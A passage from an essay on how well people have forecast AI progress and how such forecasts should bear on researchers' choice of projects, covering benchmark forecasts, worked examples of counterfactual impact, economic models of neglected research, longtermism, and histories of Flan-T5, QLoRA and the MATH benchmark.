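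| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning engineering (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | Simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
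| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

These forecasts were good, considering that the best score on OSWorld nearly tripled during the year. Only the Cybench forecast was badly wrong. Epoch AI suspects that many forecasters didn't look at past trends, or assumed that companies would avoid publishing results that made their models look like good hackers.

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck, because two errors roughly cancelled out. Participants who answered before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, when the best published score was 2 per cent, gave a median well below the eventual result. Those who answered later, after o3 had scored 24 per cent, overreacted a little, and their median was too high.

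### 2026: faster again

Ajeya Cotra came third among the 421 participants. In January 2026 Cotra published new forecasts, including ten about whether AI systems would be able to do particular tasks by the end of the year. Cotra put the chance at about 80 per cent for each of five tasks and about 20 per cent for each of five harder ones. Cotra scored them in August in *Hurtling through 2026*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026).

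By then AI systems had finished two Pokémon games and solved the hardest problem in that year's Mathematical Olympiad, both tasks on the easier list. They could probably also make a passable visual novel, a simple game told through text and pictures. A coherent four-minute film seemed likely by December. Cotra wasn't sure whether any system could organise a child's birthday party. The only item on the harder list that was close was writing a paper fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that the agents could explain their results well enough to write such a paper.

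Cotra's percentages implied that about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones would be done by the end of December. The count was already close to that in August. Cotra estimated that AI systems were reaching such milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than predicted. In January, some people whose views Cotra respected had thought the forecasts too optimistic.

The numerical forecasts became outdated faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete about half the time, based on how long they would take a human expert. The record was 4 hours 49 minutes when Cotra forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March, the forecast already looked too low.

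In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed eighteen months of forecasts by different groups in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026). He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. Todd himself had joined an expert forecasting panel in August 2025 and predicted a FrontierMath score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026, higher than most people's forecasts. The best score was 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Readers of AI Digest had correctly forecast the 2025 score many months before Todd's panel met, so Zhong was right that it matters whom one asks.

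Hardly anyone foresaw how quickly AI would come to do original mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of those prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given such a result a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027, partly expecting a large gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that require a new idea.

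### Which way the errors run

People have usually expected too little progress on benchmarks, which is the most useful fact in this record for someone choosing a project. This pattern predates ChatGPT. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 forecasting questions that had been resolved by June 2023, with periods of six months to more than six years. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers, and there was no clear bias in either direction across all questions. Some of the questions were poor measures of AI progress, such as one about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

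Forecasts about AI have also been too high at times, including on benchmarks. Planned Obsolescence reports that Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Readers of AI Digest overestimated performance on SWE-bench Verified by about 7 points. They also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 per cent did. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of code within three to six months, which did not happen across the industry in that time. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders promised within six months took six to eighteen. Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of extremely rapid progress, was only somewhat too fast by Todd's account, with events moving at 70 to 90 per cent of its pace.

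Part of the usual error comes from how people extend a trend. Todd admits overlooking that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. Scores often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. A simple model of this curve assumes that the odds of a correct answer, *p* / (1 − *p*), grow by the same factor every year. Suppose the best system scores 10 per cent when a student starts a doctorate and 20 per cent a year later. The odds have grown from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25.

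| Years after the start | Straight line | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 36% |
| 3 | 40% | 56% |
| 4 | 50% | 74% |

A student who extrapolates along a straight line expects half the benchmark to be unsolved at graduation, while one who uses an S-curve expects only about a quarter to be left. But the S-curve can also mislead. Some of the people who overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified had argued that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve, but progress slowed sooner than they expected.

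Extending the current trend is still a better starting point than instinct. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that did this, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The median of all their forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat the rule either. The tournament also covered subjects such as energy and nuclear weapons, where little changes from year to year, so trends were easier to extend there than they would be in AI. Choosing which trend to extend is harder. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether that would last, so many of Todd's forecasts assumed a pace between the old one and the new one. They were too low because the faster pace continued.

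A researcher who expects a general model to overtake their method in four years should ask whether the project would still be worth doing if that happened in two or three.

### How sure to be

Many people are also too sure of their forecasts. In late 2024, Carlini asked readers thirty questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and had them give ranges they were 90 per cent sure contained the answers. *Forecasting AI 2025 update* (Carlini, 2025) showed that many of these ranges must be wrong, even though the outcomes were not yet known. One question asked what share of human contestants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. Readers could have answered "between 0 and 100 per cent", but their ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could contain the answer, whatever it turned out to be. Some readers thought that even in 2027 AI would not reach the top half of contestants,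 which Carlini believed it had probably done already.

In the AI Digest survey, by contrast, participants gave ranges that they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the result, and on average across the five benchmarks, about 81 per cent of the ranges did. However, fewer than half of the participants gave a usable range, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest. They were also forecasting only a year ahead, on benchmarks with recent scores available. For the combined revenue of three AI companies, only 58 per cent of the ranges contained the result.

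Practice may improve forecasts. Steinhardt and the AI experts in the 2022 tournament had almost the same median forecast for MATH in 2024, about 80 per cent. But the experts gave only a 5 per cent chance to scores above 95 per cent, while Steinhardt gave that chance to scores above 97.5 per cent. Steinhardt attributes the difference to having practised more, since most beginners make their ranges too narrow.

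The width of a forecast's range can matter more to a doctoral student than its best guess. Two students might both think that a general model will most likely take about four years to overtake their method, but one is 90 per cent sure that it will take between three and a little over five years, while the other's 90 per cent range runs from one year to sixteen. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the confident student sees practically no chance of being overtaken within two years, and the other sees a chance of about one in five. Only the second student has a reason to plan a thesis whose first half would be worth something on its own. If four years is the median, both have an even chance of being overtaken before they finish a four-year doctorate, which people can easily miss when they hear "about four years".

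### A score is easier to predict than a method or a use

Steinhardt's forecast for MATH in 2023 was good, but the reasoning behind it was not a safe basis for choosing a project. Steinhardt had published a list of likely sources of improvement. One was a better way of voting among the model's many attempts at a problem, which might add perhaps 8 percentage points and possibly as many as 25. Others were more mathematical training text, better prompts for step-by-step reasoning, and larger or better-trained models.

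The winning system was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further. Steinhardt roughly estimates that about 11 of the 18 points of improvement came from GPT-4's larger size, better training and additional data. He attributes another 8 to training the model on its own correct solutions, written out one step per line, and subtracts one because the system had less specifically mathematical training than Minerva. OpenAI's researchers chose the step-by-step format only so that a program could separate the steps, not to make the model more accurate. Better voting did add about 10 points in the same paper, but that result didn't count in the contest because the method used data the rules did not allow.

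All of this is partly guesswork, since OpenAI published little about how it trained GPT-4, but it suggests that forecasts of scores are more useful for ruling out projects than for choosing among the rest. In 2022 a researcher could reasonably conclude that a specialised system scoring 55 per cent on MATH would soon be obsolete, but would have found it much harder to predict which of half a dozen techniques would replace it.

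Practical usefulness is even harder to forecast, and people have erred in both directions. The AI Digest participants expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the right one, their usual assumption that revenue would double or triple would have produced at most about $19 billion. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by December 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. People evidently found much more use for the models than forecasters had expected.

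By August 2026 AI was settling open problems in mathematics, but Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence that month, could find no documented case of an AI system organising a birthday party for twenty children from start to finish, though every part of the job seemed within reach. An AI-planned wedding looked further off, because such a project leaves little room for lapses in reliability or judgement. Cotra notes that tasks which are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI, and those tasks also make good forecasting questions. Someone who wants to make today's models useful to a hospital therefore can't conclude from a forecast of rising benchmark scores that the problem will soon be solved without their work.

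## Does a good forecast oblige a researcher to work for the future?

Zhong's first caveat implies that even a researcher who knew for certain what AI systems would be able to do in four years could choose to make current methods useful. The logic is sound, but it proves less than it seems to, and it does not rebut the reasons economists and philosophers have given for working on the future.

### From a belief to a project

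A forecast by itself doesn't oblige a researcher to prefer future impact to immediate usefulness. As Bob's choices showed, a belief about future systems doesn't settle what a researcher wants. To choose between two projects, the researcher also needs a standard for judging which outcome is better, and a forecast doesn't include one.

The claim that a choice needs more than a belief is similar to the Humean theory of motivation, which philosophers dispute. According to this theory, named after David Hume, people act only when they have a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, defends a strong version of it. Michael Huemer rejects it in the essay *Moral Motivation*, because people sometimes hold back from what they want after judging it unjust or unwise. But Huemer agrees that most beliefs don't favour any particular action. You can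 believe that the airport train is about to leave, for example, without believing that getting to the airport would be good or bad. A capability forecast is a belief of the same kind, so a researcher needs more than a forecast to choose what to work on, whether or not the Humean theory is true.

However, no forecast can establish that a researcher should prefer immediate usefulness either. The argument allows present-driven research but gives no reason to think it better.

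Zhong's caveat also doesn't excuse researchers from considering the forecast if their goal is broad enough. Many would say that they want to do as much good as they can, whoever benefits and whenever. This goal doesn't mention the future, but suppose they also expect a capability to arrive in two years and help a hundred times as many people as current systems do. The goal and the forecast together may well favour preparing for that capability, so these researchers have to compare the projects.

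Even someone who cares only about today's users needs forecasts, because they indicate how long a method will stay useful. Suppose Bob would need five months to build a classifier for the hospital with ten thousand unread comments. If he expects a general model to do the job equally well eight months from now, he can expect the hospital to get three months of use out of his work. If he expects the general model to take 29 months, that rises to two years. With the shorter forecast, he might do better to spend the five months organizing the hospital's records, since any later system would need them organized too.

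Nikil Ravi has suggested a quick test for researchers deciding what to work on. They can ask themselves whether they would be nervous about the launch of a new AI system or look forward to it. Nervousness is a sign that the work may not last. It isn't always a reason to drop the work, since even three months of use might matter a great deal to the hospital's patients.

### Two projects compared

A numerical example shows what the comparison depends on. All the figures are invented.

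Project A improves a method that people already use. At first it brings them 10 units of benefit a month, but better systems gradually replace it, so the benefit halves every 12 months. Nobody else would do the work. Over all future months the benefit adds up to

10 × 12 / ln 2 ≈ 173 units.

Project B prepares for a capability that has a 50 per cent chance of arriving. If it arrives, the preparation will be worth 40 units a month. Other people would do the same work six months later, so the project can take credit for only six months of benefit:

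0.5 × 40 × 6 = 120 units.

Counting only those six months measures *counterfactual impact*, the difference a project makes compared with what would have happened without it. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the totals.

| Assumption changed | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 173 | 120 |
| The capability is 90% likely to arrive | 173 | 216 |
| A's benefit halves every 6 months | 87 | 120 |
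| B is 3 months ahead of other people | 173 | 60 |
| B is 12 months ahead of other people | 173 | 240 |
| Somebody else would finish A 6 months later | 51 | 120 |

Project A starts out with the higher value, but B overtakes it if the capability is more than about 72 per cent likely, or if B's lead is longer than about 8.7 months. The lead matters as much as the probability, since doubling either one doubles B's value. People debating whether a capability will arrive can easily overlook who else is preparing for it.

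The last row applies the same test to A. Work on a pressing current problem loses much of its apparent value if someone else is about to finish the same work.

A forecast of faster progress can change several of these numbers. Suppose it raises the probability to 90 per cent and implies that A's benefit will halve every six months, which is plausible given Trišović's finding that scientists move on from newer models sooner. B is then worth 216 units and A only 87. But faster AI may also help everyone else to prepare. If that shrinks B's lead from six months to two, B is worth 72 units and A is worth more again. So a researcher can't conclude from a forecast of fast progress alone that B is the better project.

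The example treats a unit of benefit as equally valuable whenever it comes and whoever receives it. Someone who feels a special duty to people who need help now could reasonably give A's units more weight.

### When everyone follows the same forecast

Project B's lead depends on how many other teams are preparing for the same capability. Suppose one team would need 12 months on average, with the same chance of success every month. With two equally good teams working independently, the first success would take six months on average, and with three it would take four. The second team therefore brings the result forward by six months, which is the lead assumed for B. A third saves only two more months, and later teams save even less. The last column shows the value of the time saved, calculated as in the original example and assuming that all of it falls after the capability arrives.

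| Team joining | Time saved by joining | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 6 months | 120 |
| Third | 2 months | 40 |
| Fifth | 0.6 months | 12 |
| Tenth | 0.13 months (about 4 days) | 2.7 |

Even a perfectly accurate forecast can be poor guidance for the tenth team, whose members would do far more good with project A.

Researchers who want recognition face a similar problem. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) analyses it with a model in which a scientist can stay with everyday research or enter a race to solve a famous problem. Only the winner gets the prize, and the chance of winning is proportional to "scientific capital", which covers ability, money, staff and contacts. In one example, three linguists could try to decode newly discovered prehistoric symbols. Alice, who is renowned, has a capital of 10, a mid-career colleague has 5, and Carol,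 who is just starting out, has 4. The prize is worth 20. Participants lose 5 in total in everyday research, and each must also give up 4 to enter.

If Carol were the only one to enter, she could expect to gain 20 − 5 − 4 = 11. If Alice also enters, Carol's expected gain falls to 0.29, and if the mid-career colleague enters too, Carol should expect to lose 0.84. The problem is equally important in each case. By the paper's reasoning, the most likely outcome is that Alice and the mid-career colleague enter and Carol stays out.

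The example also shows why too many people may enter a race. When Carol joins Alice, Carol gains 0.29, but Alice's expected gain drops from 11 to 6.71, a loss Carol has no reason to count. The expected time to a solution falls from 0.5 to 0.36 in the model's units, which may or may not be worth it to society given the everyday research Carol gives up. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) concludes that in competitive markets, too many resources go into the research areas with the highest returns, and people tackle good problems too soon.

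Zhong's second caveat is that a problem may still be yours to work on even if somebody will solve it soon. Part of the reason is that you may be one of the people expected to solve it. A forecast that researchers will solve a problem within two years usually assumes that the experts keep working on it. If the forecast makes them all leave, it may turn out wrong.

But Zhong's reason, that someone with the expertise is the best person for the job, isn't quite enough, because that person should sometimes leave the job to somebody else. The better guide is *comparative advantage*, the work where a person's output is highest relative to other people's. Suppose a senior researcher could produce 8 units of useful work in a year on evaluating translations or 12 on AI agents, while a junior colleague could produce 6 on evaluation or 3 on agents. The senior researcher is better at both, but together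 they produce 18 units if the senior researcher works on agents and the junior one on evaluation, compared with 11 the other way round.

The caveat is still good advice for many specialists. Expertise takes years to build and may not transfer, so an expert who moves to the most popular problem could end up in Carol's position. *Academia x Industry* (2026) tells researchers to work out which tools and capabilities will arrive without them and to reuse those instead of reinventing them. This is compatible with Zhong's advice, even though it seems to be the opposite, because a result that depends on one expert's work won't arrive without that expert.

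*Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites earlier work showing that AI research, especially in industry, increasingly concentrates on a few tasks and methods. This doesn't prove that too many people work on them, since the popular tasks may also be the most valuable. But university researchers often lack the computing power and private data to compete on these tasks. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that companies produced 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, and argues that universities should take on neglected questions that are too speculative or too long-term to appeal to shareholders. A forecast of what large companies will do next may therefore be most useful to academics for identifying projects to avoid.

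### Why people neglect work that pays later

Crowding is a reason to expect too much work on a capability that everyone expects. The economist Daron Acemoglu reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2011). In Acemoglu's model, market incentives lead too few people to work on technologies that will pay off later, even if everyone knows they will. The main example is the car industry, which put almost all its research into petrol vehicles until the first decade of this century, although many people expected a large future market for alternatives.

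An engineer who improves a petrol car can sell the improvement at once, but one who improves an electric car has to wait until buyers want electric cars. By then, somebody else will probably have used the improvement to build a better car. A patent prevents copying, but an inventor who improves on the patented work enough normally owes its owner nothing. The engineer who made the original improvement to the electric car therefore earns little, even though that work made the later car better.

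Acemoglu sets this out in a simple model with two periods. A scientist divides working time between the technology now in use and an alternative. Let *p* be the chance that the alternative replaces the current technology in the second period, and *v* the chance that other people improve on the scientist's work before then. A successful improvement to the current technology pays in the first period. It pays again in the second if the technology is still in use and nobody has surpassed the work. Its expected reward is therefore proportional to

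1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *v*).

An improvement to the alternative pays only in the second period, with an expected reward proportional to

*p*(1 − *v*).

As *v* approaches 1, the first expression falls to 1 and the second to 0, so the scientist stops working on the alternative. A planner maximizing total output would also count what the successors gain, and would move more time to the alternative as *v* rose.

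The table shows this calculation for one invented case. In it, the alternative has an even chance of taking over, each improvement raises quality by 50 per cent, and the chance of success is the square root of the share of time spent.

| Chance that others improve on the work | Time the scientist gives the alternative | Time a planner would give it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 4% | 13% |
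| 90% | 0.2% | 15% |
| 100% | 0% | 16% |

In Acemoglu's fuller model, which covers a whole economy, every scientist may end up working on current technologies. If new technologies replace old ones often enough, moving a few scientists to the alternatives would raise long-run growth.

AI researchers mostly work for credit instead of patent income, but the incentive is similar. A researcher who builds a dataset for a capability three years away may find that a larger dataset, based on the first, gets all the citations. That is a good reason to avoid the project if the goal is recognition, but not if the goal is to help future users. Project B may also be worth more than 120 units, because the calculation left out any benefit from B after other people caught up. If their version is better because they built on B, some of its later benefit belongs to B.

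A forecast can lead many groups to race to demonstrate the expected capability first, while few prepare the data or tools that would help later researchers. Someone who wants future impact should probably look for neglected work of this kind, and the prospect of little credit may even be a sign that few others are doing it.

A field with few researchers can also be a bad place to work. In a published comment on Acemoglu's paper, Samuel Kortum (2012) conjectured that intensive research on an alternative attracts more researchers, at least up to a point, because they learn from each other. On this view, good electric cars were late mainly because too few talented people were working on batteries, rather than because of the prospect of being overtaken. Kortum called this speculative, but if it is right, the second or third team to prepare for a new capability may add more than my table of teams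 suggests, because I assumed that teams learn nothing from one another.

Acemoglu's partial remedy is to have researchers who differ from one another. Some will choose to work on the alternative because they are unusually good at it, because they are more confident than others that it will become useful, or because they enjoy it. Up to a point, their choices raise growth. Acemoglu sees this as a possible justification for universities and independent laboratories, where people can follow their own judgement instead of profit.

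Researchers' beliefs about AI differ. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), everyone who worked at a leading AI company was actively interested in the possibility that AI will automate AI research. Academics had often given it little thought. They described a culture made sceptical by decades of unfulfilled promises, and some of the more sceptical participants shared Zhong's suspicion that the companies have a motive to exaggerate. If Acemoglu is right, persuading all these researchers to accept one forecast could do harm even if it were better than most of their own.

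All of this is theory, and Acemoglu does not estimate how much research on alternatives is missing. He also points out that even if several neglected technologies would have proved valuable, that wouldn't show that investing in them was the better choice given what was known at the time.

### The objection from enormous stakes

Some philosophers think the future matters so much that comparisons like the one between A and B are irrelevant. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, which they take to begin about a hundred years from now. Their argument supplies the standard of value that a forecast lacks, so Zhong's logical point does not answer it.

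Greaves and MacAskill's case rests on how many people may live in the future. They think any reasonable estimate of the expected number is at least 10²⁴, but they also use a much more cautious figure of 10¹⁴. They assume there is at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as human extinction this century, and that a billion dollars of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1 per cent of such catastrophes. A billion dollars would then reduce the risk by one in 100,000, and $100 would reduce it by one in a trillion. With 10¹⁴ expected future people, that $100 would save 100 lives in expectation. Spending $100 on mosquito nets against malaria saves about 0.025 lives in the near future.

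Greaves and MacAskill apply the same reasoning to careers. They imagine a graduate, Adam, who can train as a development economist or as an AI safety researcher, and conclude that safety research would probably do more good in expectation. In terms of the earlier example, a project with a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a loss of a trillion units has an expected value of 1,000, several times that of A or B.

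The argument from enormous stakes is a serious one for some forecast-driven research, but it doesn't cover most of it. Greaves and MacAskill are concerned with actions that could move the world into a better or worse state that lasts for a very long time, such as human survival or extinction. A software library for the models of 2028 doesn't do that just because it is meant for the future. The argument supports Project B no more than Project A unless the preparation affects such an outcome. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest treating a preference for effects that are certain or extreme as a motivation separate from how far ahead a researcher looks. This argument depends heavily on how extreme the effects are, as well as on time.

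Even supporters of longtermism disagree about how many decisions it should govern. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) find that the standard argument directly supports only a minimal version. That version would direct significantly more money and talent towards a few risks from advanced technology, which might take less than 2 per cent of the world's income. It covers career choice, so it would apply to a student like Adam, but it may not apply to an established translation researcher choosing between two projects.

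David Thorstad (2023) makes a similar reply in *The scope of longtermism*. He accepts that longtermism may hold for philanthropists who are free to support any cause, but argues that it often fails for choices within one area, such as between two antimalaria programmes. Most researchers usually choose within one area too. Riley Harris's summary of the paper gives three reasons why longtermism often fails for such choices: the effects of an action may not last, we may be unable to predict those that do, and we may fail to recognise the best option even when we have it.

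The calculation also depends on how few people already work on the problem, and Greaves and MacAskill call this neglect crucial to their argument. When they wrote in 2021, the only major foundation with AI safety and policy as a key focus was spending less than $30 million a year on them. They aren't sure their conclusion would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects. Anyone using the argument now would therefore need to replace the 2021 figures with current ones.

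Other inputs are also disputable. Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for the effect of safety spending. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.001 per cent and a billion dollars removed only 0.001 per cent of that chance, $100 of safety spending would save 0.001 lives even with 10¹⁴ future people, fewer than $100 spent on mosquito nets. They consider this combination of numbers unreasonable but acknowledge that the issue is contentious. They also concede that the argument fails for anyone who values future welfare even modestly less just because it is in the future. Most moral philosophers reject such discounting, but economists are more divided.

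Greaves and MacAskill take the problem of tiny probabilities more seriously. Suppose you can either save a thousand lives for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives on average, but it almost certainly saves nobody, and many people would refuse it. Greaves and MacAskill reply that theories which permit refusal also have implausible consequences. They add that nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a seat belt against a one-in-a-million risk of dying, and that a whole society can change the risk of catastrophe by more than that. A single person usually can't change it by that much. On one set of their figures, a $10,000 donation lowers the risk of extinction by one in ten billion, and they admit that matters are "less clear" at this scale. An individual researcher's contribution could be similarly small.

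Suppose the calculation does favour safety research. Greaves and MacAskill argue that people then ought to choose it, or something nearly as good, as long as the personal sacrifice is comparatively small and no serious moral rule forbids it. They compare this to wartime, when people accept that they may have to give up ordinary freedoms, such as living with their families. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen argues that there are strong grounds for rejecting the principle that high stakes make the best option a duty. If Mogensen is right, a researcher could agree that safety work would do more good and still do nothing wrong by spending the year on the hospital's comments.

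## What happened when researchers bet on a forecast?

Zhong argues for planning ahead with three examples from language processing: training data that researchers could have collected sooner, software they could have written sooner, and a pair of tests that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built before any model could pass them. The essay's dates are mostly accurate. But nobody bet on the data or the software in time, and the people who built the harder test did not foresee what happened next.

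### Instruction data

A language model fresh from pre-training continues the text it gets, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers can correct this with instruction tuning, which trains the model further on many tasks phrased as requests, each with a good answer. If the tasks are varied enough, the model also gets better at following new kinds of requests.

Flan-T5, which Google released in October 2022, is a free model of this type. Users downloaded it about 600,000 times in June 2023. Zhong divides it into three components, which are the idea, the underlying model and the data. OpenAI's GPT-2 paper suggested the idea in February 2019, and Google released the underlying model, T5, that October. The data came from Super-NaturalInstructions, which researchers compiled between April 2021 and April 2022. Zhong argues that someone who had accurately foreseen the future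 could have started collecting data in February 2019 and released Flan-T5 in mid-2020.

A Flan-T5 built in 2020 would probably have lacked part of the real model's training data. According to the catalogue *Transformer models* (2023), Google trained Flan-T5 on 1,836 tasks from four sources. Chung and colleagues, who built the model, took 1,554 of them from *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), a collection of more than 1,600 tasks with instructions, assembled by 40 authors at 21 institutions. Another source consisted of problems with the reasoning written out step by step, a technique that only became popular in 2022.

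It is less clear whether an early start would have succeeded. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) applied instruction tuning to a model with 137 billion parameters (weights), using more than 60 datasets. With no worked examples in the prompt, the tuned model beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. But this success depended partly on size. In the same experiments, instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar kinds of task, and the largest T5 had only 11 billion. A small group in 2019 could easily have collected sixty datasets, seen no benefit and given up.

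Other results are more encouraging. *Adapting Language Models for Zero-shot Learning by Meta-tuning* (Zhong et al., 2021) reported gains in much smaller models from training on 43 datasets and 441 questions about them. A model with 770 million parameters scored 6.3 per cent higher than one with 220 million, and Zhong and colleagues forecast that larger models would do better still. For *The Flan Collection* (2023), Google researchers trained slightly modified T5 models of five sizes on between 8 and 1,873 tasks. All but the smallest model kept improving on tasks outside the training set as the number of training tasks grew. So a very large collection would probably have helped the T5 of 2019, if somebody had kept working long enough to build one.

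That person would also have had little competition in 2019. At least four groups published collections of this kind between April and October 2021, so anyone who started then had several competitors. There had been one earlier attempt in June 2018, when McCann and colleagues at Salesforce rewrote ten different language tasks as questions and answers and trained one model on all of them. They had the idea before Zhong's imaginary forecaster, but they had no large pre-trained model to use it on, and their system never became a common tool. The best time to publish such a collection was the eighteen months between the release of T5 in October 2019 and the first rival collections in April 2021.

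Flan-T5 came out six weeks before ChatGPT. If it had come out in mid-2020, people could have used it for more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

### Large models on small computers

At the end of February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters. Many people wanted to fine-tune it (train it a little further for their own purposes) but lacked the hardware. Ordinary fine-tuning takes about 12 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for the correction the algorithm computes at each step, and 8 for running averages of past corrections. For 65 billion parameters, that comes to 780 gigabytes. Zhong gives a graphics card with 48 gigabytes as an example of what users might have.

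A partial solution already existed. In June 2021 Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft had introduced LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. Suppose one layer of the network contains a grid of weights *W* with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, about 67 million numbers. LoRA replaces *W* with

*W* + *BA*,

where *B* has 8,192 rows and, say, 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Training only has to adjust the 262,144 numbers in *A* and *B*, less than half a per cent of the total. The memory for corrections and averages almost disappears, but the original weights still occupy 130 gigabytes.

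Tim Dettmers and colleagues solved the rest of the problem with QLoRA in May 2023, three months after LLaMA came out. They stored each original weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which reduced the 130 gigabytes to about 33 and left room on a 48-gigabyte card for everything else.

Zhong thinks that researchers could have worked on this more aggressively before the demand arrived, and that they would have had time to find the bugs. In a footnote, Zhong concedes that many people had long been working on efficient training, and guesses that they stopped short of a 65-billion-parameter model on a single card because the free models of the time weren't good enough for many commercial uses, so few people needed to fine-tune one that big. The guess is plausible, because Meta had released OPT, a free model with 66 billion parameters, in May 2022, and a team could have used it to develop and test the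 whole method nine months before LLaMA. As with Acemoglu's electric cars, improvements had little value until somebody built a product that people wanted.

Foresight was less valuable here than with Flan-T5, because even perfect preparation would have given LLaMA's users the single-card method only about three months earlier. In the earlier comparison of two invented projects, cutting project B's lead to three months made it worth much less than project A. Three months may still matter a lot when thousands of people are waiting for a tool, but to gain them a researcher would have had to predict correctly the model's size, its quality and Meta's willingness to release it.

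LoRA makes it hard to contrast planning ahead with immediate usefulness. Hu and colleagues developed it because keeping a separate full copy of GPT-3 for every application was too expensive. Within weeks of LLaMA's release, hobbyists were using it to fine-tune the smaller LLaMA models at home, and people have kept using it with later models. Dettmers had been publishing on low-precision arithmetic for neural networks since 2015, so he already had the expertise to meet demand when it finally came, which is consistent with Zhong's second caveat.

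### Tests that no model could pass

Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU in September 2020 and MATH in March 2021. Zhong remembers thinking, like many others in the field, that Hendrycks was being unreasonable, since GPT-3 solved only about 5 per cent of the MATH problems. Within two years, developers of leading models were routinely reporting scores on both. This is the only one of Zhong's three episodes in which somebody bet early and won. Zhong calls the choice of these two benchmarks controversial and admits that having talked to Hendrycks personally may be a source of bias.

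The bet may not have rested on a good forecast. In their paper on the MATH benchmark, Hendrycks and colleagues extended the trend they had measured and calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to solve 40 per cent of the problems. They concluded that making models bigger would not be enough and that the field would probably need new algorithms. Fifteen months later, Google's Minerva passed 50 per cent with 540 billion (5.4 × 10¹¹) parameters. Google had trained it on a great deal of mathematical text and taken the most common answer from many attempts, so Hendrycks and colleagues were partly right about the need for better methods. But they evidently expected progress on the benchmark to take much longer than it did.

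The mistaken forecast didn't harm the benchmark. A test that every system fails is as useless for comparing them as a saturated one, so MATH became valuable because models improved sooner than its builders had expected. Its five levels of difficulty also helped, because both weak and strong models could solve some of the problems. Builders who can't forecast the pace of progress can at least include problems with a wide range of difficulty.

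Other researchers who built hard tests benefited less. In May 2019 researchers released SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks chosen for their difficulty, because systems had overtaken its predecessor in about a year. By January 2021, 20 months later, the best systems scored above the human baseline. The MATH benchmark lasted about twice as long. OpenAI reported a score of 94.8 per cent for its o1 model in September 2024, 42 months after MATH came out.

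Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, lasted less time than either. The best score was about 5 per cent when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version and Epoch AI declared it saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

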